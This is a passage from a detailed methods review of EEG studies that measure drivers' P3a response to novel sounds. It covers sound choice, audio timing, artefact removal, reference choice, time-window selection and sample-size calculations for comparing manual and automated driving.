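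A larger set of sounds would also help. Friedman and colleagues mention a collection of 96 environmental sounds with data on how people name them, enough for three sets of 30 if few prove unsuitable for drivers. If each drive used a different set, and the sets were rotated between participants, drivers would hear each sound three times instead of nine and still hear 90 novel sounds per drive. This seems a better compromise than playing each sound only once, which would keep them all new but leave 30 per drive and raise the remaining background activity in the earlier example from 2.1 to 3.7 microvolts.

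Researchers could also test each condition on a different day. In Debener and colleagues' study, people with a large response in one session tended to have a large one a week later (r = 0.79), so individual differences would be fairly stable. But drivers would have to return and have the electrodes refitted each time.

### Loudness, headphones and road noise

A sound can attract attention simply because it is louder than the others. Scheer and colleagues therefore kept all their sounds close to 60 dB, with a standard deviation of 0.31 dB. In the ageing study, Friedman and colleagues matched the peaks of the environmental sounds to those of the tones.

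Sounds with matched peaks can still differ in total acoustic energy. A hammer blow and a laugh can reach the same peak, but the hammer blow dies away at once while the laugh continues. The sounds in the Utrecht set last from 159 to 399 ms, and at the same average level the longest carries about 4 dB more energy than the shortest. Cutting all the sounds to the same length and then matching their average level equalizes their energy. They still will not seem equally loud, because people hear low frequencies less well than those around 1000 Hz or higher, so a brief listening test is a useful final check.

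The right sound level depends on the vehicle. The Tübingen experiment took place in a quiet room, while Figalová and colleagues used 75 dB in a moving car. Road noise can make a sound harder or impossible to hear, especially when the two share frequencies. Much of the noise inside a car is low in pitch, so it probably obscures a 300 Hz tone more than one at 700 or 1000 Hz.

Background sound may also change the response to tones that people can still hear. *Taking off the training wheels* describes an oddball task that people did while cycling outdoors and sitting in an isolated room. For both standard and target tones, the N1 was larger outdoors, and the P2, a positive wave that follows it, was smaller. One suggested explanation is that the brain was filtering out environmental noise at similar frequencies. Cycling differs from sitting in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate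 the effect of noise.

This matters most when researchers compare a moving car with a parked one, because the noise changes along with the driver's task. Manual and automated drives at the same speed are easier to compare. Figalová and colleagues told manual drivers to match the automated car's speeds. A microphone in the cabin would show whether the noise was similar.

Headphones keep the level at the ear nearly constant when drivers turn their heads, and they block some road noise, but they may also block a real horn or the car's own alerts. Loudspeakers leave the ears free, and a bark from the back of the cabin is more like a real event than one in a headset. However, the level changes as the driver's head moves, a safety driver hears the test sounds too, and drivers may find it harder to tell a test sound from a real one. Headphones seem preferable on a closed track with a safety driver,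 while loudspeakers make more sense in traffic, where drivers need to hear what is around them.

### Emotional sounds, horns and sirens

The set that Scheer and Figalová used leaves out strongly emotional sounds, such as sexual ones. These might evoke a large response however busy the driver was, and people react to them differently. Some of the remaining sounds still mean more to some people than to others. Scheer and colleagues' set included sounds of babies and dogs, for example, and a crying baby may affect a parent more than someone without children. This matters little when researchers compare each driver's responses across several drives, but it makes comparisons between drivers less reliable.

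Horns, sirens and screeching tyres are more of a problem. Drivers who hear a horn may brake or swerve before they remember it came from the headphones. If they hear horns often, they may learn to ignore them, including a real one later in the drive. Sounds that resemble the car's own alerts carry the same risks.

Sounds such as car horns also make the P3a harder to interpret. Friedman and colleagues point out that a horn is more salient to someone driving in the rush hour than to a pedestrian. It may likewise matter more to a driver who is steering than to one who has been told to relax while the car drives. Horns could then produce a larger P3a in manual driving because they are more relevant there, even if drivers have no more attention to spare.

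In *Electrophysiological correlates of attentional monitoring during a complex driving simulation task*, Gianfranchi, Mento and colleagues (2020) used traffic sounds in a moped simulator, where a mistaken reaction could not hurt anyone. Twenty-four people watched a video of one course and then rode six courses. Meanwhile, they heard a passive multi-feature oddball sequence, in which the rare sounds differ from the standard in several ways. Some of these sounds were related to traffic and others were not.

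The traffic sounds evoked a larger P3a than the pure tones, but they were also more complex, so their relevance to driving may not explain the difference. Gianfranchi and colleagues attribute their results to both complexity and salience. Comparing traffic sounds with barks or laughs of similar complexity would better test the effect of relevance.

The P3a to traffic sounds also grew in the second block of riding, as people learned to ride safely. The researchers conclude that riding by then took less attention and left more for the sounds. Habituation should have reduced the response over the same period, so the effect of practice may have been larger than it appears. But the riders may also have learned to listen for traffic as they improved, which would have made the sounds more important to them. For a study in a real car, it is safer to leave traffic sounds out. Researchers interested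 in them can test them in a simulator and analyse them separately from the other novel sounds.

### Using sounds that occur naturally

An oddball sequence is artificial because real roads don't produce a beep every second or two. In *EEG Signatures of Auditory Distraction*, Korte, Haupt and Bleichner (2025) instead played 23 people a recording of a busy city street through two loudspeakers. The sound averaged 51 dB(A), a decibel scale that gives less weight to low frequencies. The participants searched for objects in detailed pictures or transcribed handwritten notes, in 45-minute blocks.

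A program found the salient moments in the recording. It measured how much energy the sound gained at each frequency from one hundredth of a second to the next, subtracted the average over about half a second, and marked the peaks that remained. The researchers then averaged the EEG around these peaks, as they would around the novel sounds in an oddball sequence.

The peaks evoked a P3a between 250 and 350 ms, which was larger when the change in the sound was greater. During transcription, the time between two keystrokes was on average 21 to 36 ms longer when a peak fell between them, similar to the delay of about 25 ms that novel sounds cause in the digit task. There was no clear RON. Without a standard tone, the researchers could not measure an MMN or calculate the usual difference wave.

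The P3a did not differ significantly between the picture search and the transcription, although Korte and colleagues consider transcription the more complex task. It also stayed about the same when participants had to listen for church bells. That fits the experiment by Scheer and colleagues, in which telling participants to listen for one tone changed only the part of the response after about 395 ms, later than the period Korte and colleagues measured. But all participants did the blocks in the same order, so habituation could have hidden an effect of the bells or the task. The method looks promising for detecting natural distractions, but a test of drivers' attention needs a response that changes with the demands of the task.

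In a car, the method could use real sounds recorded by a microphone in the cabin, with no headphones or beeps. But a driver who hears a lorry pass may also see it and feel the car move, so the brain's response would not be to the sound alone. Manual and automated drives would also contain different sounds, which the researcher would have to match for suddenness. Playing the same street recording in every drive would avoid both problems, but drivers would then hear engines and motorcycles that were not there.

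## Recording the response in a vehicle and computing its size

In the Ulm test-track study, each 17-minute drive produced a recording from 32 electrodes and a list of the times of 630 sounds. The researchers had to turn these into one number, the size of the P3a for that driver in that drive. To do so they had to line up the sounds with the EEG, clean the recording, average the responses, and decide where and when to measure. The main research groups handle most of these steps differently:

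| | van der Heiden and colleagues, Utrecht | Scheer and colleagues, Tübingen | Figalová and colleagues, Ulm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes on the scalp | 64 | 26 | 32 |
| Reference | Average of the two mastoids | Linked mastoids | Average of all electrodes |
| Frequencies kept | 0.16 to 30 Hz | 1 to 15 Hz | 0.1 to 30 Hz |
| Blinks | Estimate and subtract | Discard the epoch | Remove by independent component analysis |
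| Baseline before the sound | 100 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Place of measurement | FCz | Every electrode | Average of Fz, FC1 and FC2 |
| Time of measurement | 325 to 375 ms | Every point from 100 to 900 ms | 329 to 379 ms |

The mastoids are the bony bumps behind the ears. FCz is an electrode on the midline, slightly in front of the top of the head. Fz is further forward, and FC1 and FC2 are just to the left and right of FCz.

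### Lining up the sounds and the EEG

Averaging works only if every stretch of EEG starts at the same moment relative to the sound. In a car, a laptop usually plays the sounds while a separate amplifier records the EEG, and each device has its own clock. Figalová and colleagues used Lab Streaming Layer, open-source software that puts data from several devices on a common timeline.

Sound times can be wrong even when all the recordings share a timeline, because the log usually shows when the program sent the command to play a sound, and the sound card or headphones may play it later. Van der Heiden and colleagues found during their analysis that every sound had started 50 ms later than the log showed. Their measurement window was only 50 ms wide, so without a correction, a window of 325 to 375 ms on the logged clock would have covered 275 to 325 ms after the real sound and missed the intended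 period completely. They shifted the log by 50 ms and subtracted the same amount from the reaction times of participants who pressed a button.

Researchers can correct for a known constant delay, but a delay that varies from sound to sound blurs the averaged wave in a way that no single shift can repair. As an invented example, suppose the P3a is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 ms, and the delay varies with a standard deviation of 30 ms. The peak of the averaged wave then falls to 40/√(40² + 30²), or 80%, of its true height. If the laptop is busier in the automated drives than in the manual ones, for example because it also logs data from the automation, the delay may vary more in the automated drives and produce a smaller P3a for technical reasons alone.

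The best way to check the timing of the sounds is to feed the headphone signal into a spare channel of the EEG amplifier and compare it with the logged times. Researchers should do this with the equipment installed in the car, for several hundred sounds, and again whenever they change the laptop, headphones or software. Wireless headphones need particular care because they often add a long delay.

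### Filtering and removing artefacts

Filters remove activity that is too slow or too fast to be part of the response. A high-pass filter removes slow drifts, which can come from sweat or a shifting electrode. A low-pass filter removes fast activity, much of it from muscles. Researchers normally filter the whole recording before cutting it into segments, because filters distort the ends of short segments.

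The Utrecht and Ulm studies used high-pass filters with low cutoffs, at 0.16 and 0.1 Hz. Scheer and colleagues used a 1 Hz cutoff, which removes more drift but can also shrink slow brain responses and add artificial dips before and after a large positive wave. A dip after the P3a would overlap with the RON. Part of the RON in a strongly filtered recording could therefore be an artifact of filtering the P3a, and anything that reduced the P3a would seem to reduce the RON as well. Repeating the analysis with a lower cutoff would test this.

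The next problem is bad electrodes. Figalová and colleagues compared each channel with an estimate of what it should show. If the correlation was below 0.78 for more than half the time, they replaced the channel by interpolation, which estimates a missing signal from other electrodes. They replaced an average of about 5 of the 32 channels per person. If a replaced channel is used to measure the P3a, that driver's result comes partly from electrodes elsewhere on the head.

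Blinks are harder to deal with. A blink can produce 100 microvolts or more at the front of the scalp, near the place where researchers measure a P3a of a few microvolts. The three groups used different remedies, each with its own risk:

- The Utrecht group recorded eye movements with electrodes around the eyes, estimated how strongly the eye signal spread to each scalp electrode, and subtracted that share. But electrodes near the eyes also pick up brain activity from the front of the head, so the subtraction can remove some of the P3a.
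- The Tübingen group discarded every stretch of EEG that contained a blink or eye movement. This leaves the remaining data untouched but can cost many sounds. If drivers blink less while steering, it also costs more sounds in the automated drives.
- The Ulm group used independent component analysis. A program called ICLabel classified each source that the analysis found, and the researchers kept those that most likely came from the brain. A source that mixes brain and muscle activity may end up on the wrong side of that decision.

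Independent component analysis works better on data without slow drifts, but a high-pass filter strong enough to remove them may distort the P3a. The Ulm group therefore filtered a copy of the recording at 1.25 Hz and ran the analysis on the copy. They then applied the resulting separation to the original data, which kept its slow activity.

Artefacts distort the averaged response most when the sounds trigger them. Blinks at random moments tend to average out, but if a novel sound such as a bark makes drivers blink or tense their necks, the artefact comes at about the same delay each time and stays in the average. Subtracting the response to the standard sound does not remove it, because the standard does not startle drivers. Comparing the eye channels after novel and standard sounds would show whether this happens.

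Artefacts can also differ between conditions. A manual driver turns the wheel and looks into the curves, while a Level 3 driver may sit almost still, so a difference in measured P3a between the two could come partly from neck muscle activity and eye movements. The distribution of the response across the scalp gives some help in distinguishing a P3a from muscle activity, because a P3a is largest near the front and centre, while muscle activity is usually strongest at the edges of the cap.

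*Investigating Established EEG Parameter During Real-World Driving* (Protzak and Gramann, 2018) gives an idea of how much a moving car degrades the data. Fifteen people did a listening task in a laboratory, and another fifteen did it while driving a VW Touran at 40 km/h on a former airfield. A simulated speech system repeated a name the person had said, but one time in five it repeated only the last syllable. People had to judge whether the system was right, so the response was a P3b rather than a P3a.

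Automatic cleaning rejected 14% of the trials in the laboratory and 29% in the car, even though the criteria were slightly more lenient in the car. The researchers also recorded fewer trials in the car because the sessions took longer to prepare and run. This left 217 usable trials per person from the laboratory and 102 from the car. By the square-root rule, that difference alone makes the background activity about 46% larger in the average from the car. The brain response to the wrong feedback was still clear in both places, so recording in a car is feasible, but it needs more sounds than the same test in a laboratory.

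### From single sounds to an average

After cleaning the recording, researchers cut out the segment around each sound, called an epoch. They then subtract from each epoch the average voltage in the period before the sound. This baseline correction sets the starting level to zero, which reduces the effect of any remaining drift.

Baseline correction can also introduce errors. If the voltage before the sound is 2 microvolts too high, the correction lowers the whole epoch, including the P3a, by 2 microvolts. Averaging across epochs removes random errors but not systematic ones. For instance, a driver who has learned the rhythm of the sounds may prepare for the next one, and this preparation may differ between manual and automated driving. A longer baseline reduces the random error, as long as it doesn't overlap the response to the previous sound.

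Researchers then reject epochs that still look wrong. Van der Heiden and colleagues discarded an epoch if the voltage jumped too quickly, if it varied by more than 100 microvolts, or if it hardly varied at all, which suggests a dead electrode. Figalová and colleagues looked for sudden steps of more than 50 microvolts.

The Ulm group's final averages used about three-quarters of the sounds played, although the group reports keeping 84% of the epochs. Each driver heard 1,890 sounds over the three drives. On average, the researchers kept 1,423 epochs per person and rejected 286, which leaves about 180 sounds unaccounted for. Most of these probably fell in noisy stretches that an earlier cleaning step had already removed. If novel sounds were lost at the same rate as the others, about 68 of the 90 in each drive remained.

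The number of rejected epochs also varied widely between drivers, with a standard deviation of 238. Papers should report how many novel sounds remained in each condition, because an overall percentage doesn't show whether, for example, twice as many were lost in manual driving as in automated driving.

### Computing the difference wave and the mean amplitude

Let N(t) be the average response to the novel sounds at time t after the start of the sound, and S(t) the average response to the standard tone. The difference wave is

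D(t) = N(t) − S(t)

The mean amplitude A is the average of the difference wave over the m time points in the chosen window:

A = [D(t₁) + D(t₂) + … + D(tₘ)] / m

The invented example below gives values in microvolts for one driver in a manual drive. It has only five time points, while a real 50 ms window contains about 25 at 500 measurements per second.

| Time after the sound | 330 ms | 340 ms | 350 ms | 360 ms | 370 ms |
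|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel sounds, N(t) | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Standard tone, S(t) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference, D(t) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The differences add up to 25, so the mean amplitude is 25/5 = 5.0 microvolts. If the same calculation gives 3.6 microvolts for an automated drive, the P3a is 1.4 microvolts smaller in that drive.

If a 50 ms audio delay went unnoticed, the window would cover 280 to 320 ms after the real sound, where the wave is still rising. If the difference wave from the manual drive is 0.6, 1.2, 2.0, 2.8 and 3.4 microvolts there, the mean amplitude is 2.0 microvolts instead of 5.0. The automated drive might give 1.4 microvolts instead of 3.6, and the difference between the drives would shrink from 1.4 microvolts to 0.6.

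The subtraction can mislead too. If the response to the standard tone grows by 1 microvolt in one drive and the response to the novel sounds stays the same, the difference wave shrinks by 1 microvolt. Scheer and colleagues saw no visible effect of steering on the response to the standards, but another study might. Plotting the novel response N(t) and the standard response S(t) separately for each condition lets readers check which of them changed.

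Some researchers measure the highest point of the wave instead of the mean. In the example, the peak is 6.0 microvolts. The peak is a poor choice when one condition is noisier than the other, because random fluctuations push the highest point up. Luck and Gaspelin (2017), in *How to get statistically significant effects in any ERP experiment*, point out that the mean amplitude has no such bias, since noise is as likely to lower it as to raise it. In a car, movement during the manual drives may leave fewer usable sounds, which would make the average noisier and inflate its peak.

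### Choosing the time window

If a researcher sees that the waves for manual and automated driving differ most between, say, 410 and 460 ms, and then tests that period, a false positive becomes much more likely. Both waves contain random fluctuations, so with enough time points and electrodes they will differ somewhere by chance.

Luck and Gaspelin demonstrated this with real recordings from 12 people who had watched letters and digits on a screen. They randomly divided each person's 640 responses to the frequent category into groups of 512 and 128, and pretended that the smaller group contained repeated stimuli. Any difference between the groups was therefore due to chance. They then looked at the averages and chose times and electrodes where the two waves seemed to differ, which meant making hundreds of comparisons by eye and reporting only a few. The chosen comparisons gave statistically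 significant effects, one with p = .026.

If c independent statistical tests each have a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^c. That is 14% for three tests and 51% for fourteen.

One safe way to choose the measurement window is to take it from an earlier study. Van der Heiden and colleagues did this, measuring the response at FCz from 325 to 375 ms, following Wester and colleagues. As Brooks (2017) explains, random fluctuations in the new data can't influence the choice, but the timing of a response may differ between experiments. Protzak and Gramann found that the response peaked at about 790 ms in the laboratory and 900 ms in the car, so the laboratory window would not have included the peak in the car. Slower processing during driving could explain the shift, but so could a difference in the audio equipment. Any timing error in the earlier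 study also carries over to the new one.

The Ulm group used another solution, the collapsed localizer. They averaged the difference waves from manual, Level 2 and Level 3 driving into one wave and found its peak, at 354 ms. They then measured each condition separately over the 25 ms on either side of that peak, from 329 to 379 ms (the paper once gives the end of the window as 374 ms). They had already chosen frontal electrodes because earlier research had found the P3a there.

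This works because the average of the manual and automated waves does not show which condition is larger. Suppose a random fluctuation raises the manual wave by 1 microvolt at some moment and lowers the automated wave by the same amount. A researcher looking for differences would notice this fluctuation, but it cancels in the average. When two measurements have independent noise of equal variance, their sum is uncorrelated with their difference.

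Placing the measurement window around the peak of the combined wave protects less against bias if one condition is noisier. The peak is then more likely to fall on a random high point in the noisier condition, which will make that condition's P3a appear larger. Bias can also arise if the responses differ in timing, because the combined peak falls closer to the peak of the larger response and the window fits the smaller one less well. Having equal numbers of usable sounds in each condition helps keep the noise similar, and plotting the conditions' waves separately shows whether their timing differs.

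The collapsed localizer can also lead researchers to measure different parts of the response in different studies. Figalová, Pollatos and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Drivers' Mental Workload*, used this method in a driving simulator and found a peak at 328 ms. They measured the response only at Fz, from 303 to 353 ms, which overlaps the test-track window by 24 ms. In the steering experiment by Scheer and colleagues, the steering-sensitive part of the P3a had an early phase from 280 to 330 ms and a late phase from 330 to 430 ms. If those times apply to drivers in general, the simulator study measured some of each phase and the test-track study measured almost only the late one.

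Scheer and colleagues tested every electrode at every time point between 100 and 900 ms instead of choosing a time window. At 256 measurements per second, each comparison required about 5,300 tests, of which about 270 would be significant by chance without a correction. They used a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. This approach can miss a small effect that a well-chosen window would detect.

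The same researchers then tested individual participants at the times and electrodes found in this search. Some of these tests repeated the search's comparison of steering with watching on the same data, so they probably overstate how many people showed a reduction. The tests comparing hard with easy steering are less prone to this bias because the times and electrodes were not chosen for that difference.

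The simplest plan for a new study of drivers is to publish the choice of electrode and time window before collecting data, and to name the collapsed localizer as the fallback if the response comes at an unexpected time. Repeating the analysis with the window shifted 10 or 20 ms earlier and later would show whether the result depends on its exact timing.

### Why microvolts from two studies may not be comparable

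The average P3a was between 6.2 and 10.3 microvolts in the Utrecht study, depending on the driving condition, and between 0.9 and 1.4 microvolts on the test track. The two groups measured voltage against different references, so the simulator drivers did not necessarily respond six or seven times as strongly.

With a mastoid reference, the value at FCz is the voltage there minus the average voltage behind the ears. With an average reference, the value is the voltage at the chosen electrodes minus the average of all the electrodes. The P3a is positive over much of the head, so subtracting the average of all the electrodes often removes part of it.

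An invented example shows how much the computed size of the same brain response can differ between methods. Suppose that, measured against a distant neutral point, a novel sound produces 7 microvolts at FCz, an average of 6 at Fz, FC1 and FC2, −1 at the mastoids, and an average of 4 across all the electrodes. The mastoid method gives 7 − (−1) = 8 microvolts, and the average-reference method gives 6 − 4 = 2 microvolts.

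No fixed factor converts the response size measured with one reference into the size measured with the other. The ratio depends on how the response spreads over the head and on which electrodes the cap has. If automation changes both the spread and the strength of the response, even the difference between two conditions may look larger with one reference than with the other. Anyone with raw data that include the mastoids can change the reference with a simple subtraction. Reporting both versions would make driving studies much easier to compare.

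The reference is probably not the only reason for the gap. The Ulm study played novel sounds more frequently and repeated them more often, its drivers were older on average, and its data cleaning removed every source that did not look like brain activity. Each of these differences could have reduced the measured response. Researchers often compare studies using standardised effect sizes, which have no units.

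### How many drivers a study needs

When each person takes part in both conditions, a common effect size is d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the change across people. A d of 0.5 means that the average change is half as large as its typical variation from person to person. For a comparison of two conditions in n people, the F value equals n × d², so

d = √(F/n)

The passive group of Wester and colleagues had ten people and an F of 32.12, so d = √(32.12/10) = 1.8, an extremely large effect. Van der Heiden and colleagues used this effect size to plan their own study. Their software calculated that four participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.8 with a one-sided test at the 5% level. They expected to need more because they were adding an automated condition and comparing active with passive groups, so they set a minimum of 16 and tested 18.

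That caution was sensible, because an effect size from ten people is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval here runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.8. The F of 3.66 in Wester and colleagues' active group gives a d of only 0.6. Comparing a stationary scene with driving is also likely to give a larger effect than comparing two kinds of driving. In the 2018 study, the effect was 1.21 for stationary against manual driving, 0.71 for stationary against automated driving, and 0.51 for automated against manual driving.

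For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, a good approximation for the number of people is

n = 7.85/d² + 2

rounded up. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance and 0.84 provides the 80% power. The extra 2 allows for having to estimate the variation from a small sample. An effect of 0.5 gives 31.4 + 2, or 34 people. An effect of 0.4 gives 49.1 + 2, or 52 people. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many participants do we have to include in properly powered experiments*, likewise recommends over 50 for an effect of 0.4, which he considers a good first estimate of the smallest effect worth looking for in psychology.

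By this standard, the 18 people in the Utrecht study were enough to detect an effect of 0.71. For an effect of 0.51, the one that matters most for automation, they gave only a slightly better than even chance of a significant result. For the test-track differences between manual and automated driving, dividing each estimate by its standard error and by √30 gives a d of roughly 0.5 for Level 3 and 0.4 for Level 2. Thirty drivers were nearly enough to detect the Level 3 difference but only about half the number needed for Level 2.

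The simulator study by Figalová and colleagues tested 23 participants and reported an effect of 0.404 between an easy and a hard driving task. A two-sided test with that many participants would detect a true effect of 0.4 less than half the time. The reported p value of .033 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .066. The paper's averages also differ in the opposite direction to its conclusion. These problems make the result a weak basis for planning another study.

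Small published studies also tend to overestimate effects, because only unusually large estimates reach significance when power is low, and significant results are more likely to be published. A researcher who plans around a published effect may therefore recruit too few drivers. Planning for an effect size of 0.4 is safer than planning for 1.8, even if the only earlier study found 1.8.

Even larger samples are needed to test interactions, such as whether automation affects the P3a more in older drivers than in younger ones, or more in an active group than in a passive one. Brysbaert gives sample sizes of 100, 200 and more for such designs. With nine people in each group, the Utrecht study could not have ruled out a moderate interaction between the instruction and the kind of driving.

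### How many sounds each driver needs

Playing more sounds to each driver also increases statistical power, because the noise in each driver's average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sounds. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many sounds.

Boudewyn, Luck and colleagues (2017), in *How many trials does it take to get a significant ERP effect*, tested how the number of trials affects statistical power. They recorded EEG from 40 students during a task with arrows, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of people and trials from the data and checked how often these simulated experiments found an effect. For small effects in small samples, going from 8 to 16 trials more than doubled the power. When power was already high, extra trials added little. The study measured brain responses to errors and to the preparation of hand movements, not the P3a, but the same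 reasoning about trials and power applies.

Suppose a study compares two drives. Each driver's measured change has two sources of variation. Drivers truly differ in how much their P3a changes, with a standard deviation of τ, and each average contains noise that depends on σ, the standard deviation of the background activity. If each drive has Nₙ novel sounds and Nₛ standards, the standard deviation of the measured change is

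√[τ² + 2σ²(1/Nₙ + 1/Nₛ)]

The 2 is there because each drive contributes its own noise. As an invented example, let the average change be 1.5 microvolts, τ be 2 microvolts and σ be 15 microvolts, with five standards for each novel sound as at Ulm:

| Usable novel sounds per drive | Standard deviation of the change | d | Drivers needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.7 µV | 0.32 | 79 |
| 45 | 4.0 µV | 0.38 | 58 |
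| 90 | 3.2 µV | 0.47 | 37 |
| 180 | 2.6 µV | 0.57 | 27 |
| No limit | 2.0 µV | 0.75 | 16 |

The average change is 1.5 microvolts in every row, but d more than doubles from the top row to the bottom. An effect size therefore depends on the measurement as well as the drivers. A study with few usable sounds will report a smaller d than one with many, even if automation affects the drivers in the same way.

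In this example, increasing the number of novel sounds from 30 to 90 reduces the required sample by 42 drivers, while going from 90 to 180 reduces it by only ten more. The table also overstates the benefit of long sessions, because its figures ignore the fact that the P3a habituates and drivers get tired. For most studies in a car, about 90 usable novel sounds per condition is a reasonable target, which means playing about 120 if a quarter of them will be lost. Adding standard sounds helps very little, since the novel sounds contribute most of the measurement noise.

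### Why a group result does not apply to one driver

A significant difference between averages shows that the P3a changes in a certain direction on average, but it may change in the other direction in many people. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.51 means that about 30% of the measured changes are in the opposite direction to the average change, which is five or six people in a sample of 18.

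A single measurement is an unreliable way to judge a driver's attention. In the Utrecht study, the P3a averaged 7.8 microvolts in automated driving and 6.2 in manual driving, with standard deviations of about 3 microvolts between people. A researcher guessing the condition from one person's value could do little better than set a cut-off at 7 microvolts, which would give the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A small P3a may mean that the driver has little attention to spare, or that their P3a is always small.

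Comparing each driver's results across two drives removes that stable difference but not the noise. In the invented example with 90 novel sounds, noise alone gives the measured change between drives a standard deviation of about 2.4 microvolts. A driver whose P3a did not change could easily show an apparent rise or fall of 4 microvolts, nearly three times the average effect.

Scheer and colleagues tested individuals more formally, with a permutation test. For each participant, they measured the response to every sound and calculated how strongly two conditions differed. They then randomly shuffled the sounds between the conditions 10,000 times, recalculating the difference each time. If the real difference was larger than 95% of the random ones, they counted that person as showing an effect. More people showed a reduced response when steering was hard than when it was easy, but a few showed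 a reduction only in the easy condition. With 24 participants, one or two would pass the test by chance for each part of the response.

A permutation test can support a claim about one driver over a whole session, for example that the driver's P3a was smaller in the manual drives. The test needs dozens of novel sounds from each condition, which take about a quarter of an hour to collect at the rate used on the test track. If a system in the car had to determine whether the driver could take over within the next ten seconds, at most one novel sound would play in that time.

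## Checking that the response follows known demands

If a smaller P3a means a task left less attention for the sound, making the task harder should make the P3a smaller. To test this, researchers need a task whose difficulty they can set. They can't test it by comparing manual and automated driving, because nobody knows beforehand how much attention each leaves.

Comparing the P3a during easy and hard versions of the same task gives better evidence that it follows demand than comparing a task with no task, as Wester and colleagues did with driving. The second comparison is not enough because someone who starts to steer also moves their hands, worries about mistakes and becomes less bored, and any of these could change the response to a bark. Most of these things are similar in the easy and hard versions.

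### Steadying a rolling line

Scheer and colleagues made both comparisons with 24 people, whose average age was 28. The screen showed a fixed horizontal line and a second line that kept rolling about its centre, like the horizon seen from an aircraft cockpit in turbulence. Participants pushed a sidestick left or right to level the rolling line, and ignored the tones and environmental sounds in their headphones. In the viewing trials they watched a recording of the steering task, so they saw much the same thing without controlling it.

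A computer made the line roll by adding ten sine waves:

f(t) = A₁ sin(ω₁t + φ₁) + … + A₁₀ sin(ω₁₀t + φ₁₀)

Here A is the size of each wave, ω its frequency and φ its starting point. The slowest wave had a cycle of 16 seconds and the fastest about a third of a second, so the sum looked unpredictable. To make steering harder, the researchers enlarged the faster waves, which made the line change direction more often. For example, a wave with a 3.6-second cycle had a size of 0.63 degrees in the hard version and 0.40 in the easy one, while the slowest wave was nearly the same in both.

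They also made steering harder by switching the stick from controlling the line's speed to controlling its acceleration, as Kramer, Wickens and colleagues had done in their tracking experiment. If u is the stick's position and v is the line's turning speed, v = 1.5u in the easy version and dv/dt = 5u in the hard one. In the hard version, the line keeps turning after the stick returns to the centre, and the person has to push the other way to stop it.

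Each participant came on two days, one for each kind of difficulty. A day had four blocks, each with two steering trials and one viewing trial of nearly four and a half minutes. Steering error and NASA-TLX ratings both confirmed that the hard versions were harder:

| What changed | Easy version | Hard version | Effect on steering error | Effect on rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the line | Fewer fast rolls | More fast rolls | d = 1.4 | d = 0.7 |
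| Action of the stick | Sets the speed | Sets the acceleration | d = 0.4 | d = 0.7 |

Steering reduced the response to environmental sounds in three periods. The early P3a shrank between 280 and 330 ms at the front and centre of the head, the late P3a between 330 and 430 ms nearer the middle, and the RON between 500 and 550 ms. The MMN did not shrink, so the brain apparently still detected the odd sounds during steering. Steering did not change the response to the deviant beeps at any electrode or time.

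This is good evidence that the P3a falls when people take control of something, because the display was very similar in the two conditions. However, participants saw the same recording in every viewing trial, eight times over the two days. They may have become bored and listened to the sounds instead, which would have made the difference larger.

### Why a bark and a beep might behave differently

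Scheer and colleagues suggest that a bark draws more attention than a beep, and that steering left drivers with enough attention for the beep but less than the bark would normally take. On this account, if a person has R units of attention, the task takes m, and the sound would take q if enough were available, the sound receives the smaller of q and R − m.

Suppose that R is 100, a bark would take 50 and a beep 15. The units and numbers are invented:

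| Condition | Task takes | Left over | Bark receives | Beep receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 10 | 90 | 50 | 15 |
| Easy steering | 60 | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Hard steering | 75 | 25 | 25 | 15 |

Under the rule, a very light task may have no effect on the P3a, because it leaves enough attention for a full response even to a bark. The rule can still be proved wrong, because it predicts that once a task is demanding enough to reduce the response to a bark, a task that takes more of the same attention will reduce it further.

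### What the tests of individuals add

The steering experiment is less convincing on this point. Scheer and colleagues relied on permutation tests of individuals and did not report a test of the average difference between easy and hard steering. In the individual tests, hard steering reduced the early P3a, the late P3a and the RON in more people than easy steering did, whichever way the researchers had made steering harder.

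The researchers also compared hard steering with easy steering in each person. More people showed a reduced P3a when the stick's action changed than when the line's movement did. (One sentence in the paper's discussion says the reverse, but this is probably a slip, since the results and the conclusion agree.) People rated the two changes as about equally demanding, and faster rolling of the line harmed their steering much more. The P3a therefore doesn't simply follow either steering error or how demanding people find a task. It may depend more on having to plan ahead, which would fit the finding by Isreal and colleagues that more frequent changes of direction did not reduce the P300 to counted tones.

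Counts like these are hard to interpret because a test on one person's data can easily miss a real effect. Each trial contained about 20 environmental sounds. If two of the four blocks on each day were easy and two hard, each person heard about 80 in each version. Suppose hard steering lowered everyone's P3a by 1.5 microvolts, and the response to a single sound varied with a standard deviation of 15 microvolts. The difference between two averages of 80 sounds would then have a standard error of 15 × √(2/80), or 2.4 microvolts. Only about 16% of people, or four out of 24, would show a significant drop in a one-sided test at the 5% level, even though the effect was present in all of them.

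The comparison of counts also needs its own test. If difficulty made no difference, people who showed a reduction in only one version would be equally likely to show it in either. Suppose eight people showed it only in the hard version and two only in the easy one. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The consistent direction across both kinds of difficulty and all three parts of the response is encouraging, but the three parts come from the same sounds in the same people, so they are not independent confirmations.

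Some participants may have found even the hard version easy. Scheer and colleagues recommend that future studies adjust the difficulty for each person so that everyone steers clearly worse in the hard version. They also suggest using sounds that are harder to recognise, since these evoke larger responses and may be more difficult to learn to ignore.

### Driving by remembered speed signs

Figalová and colleagues varied the difficulty of driving itself in the simulator study with 23 drivers. Participants drove along a rural road while a speed sign appeared for three seconds out of every 20. In the easy condition (0-back), they drove at the speed on the latest sign. In the hard condition (2-back), they drove at the speed shown two signs earlier. For example, after signs for 80, 60 and 100 km/h, a driver had to drive at 80 and remember the other two speeds. Each condition lasted about 17 minutes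 and contained 52 signs.

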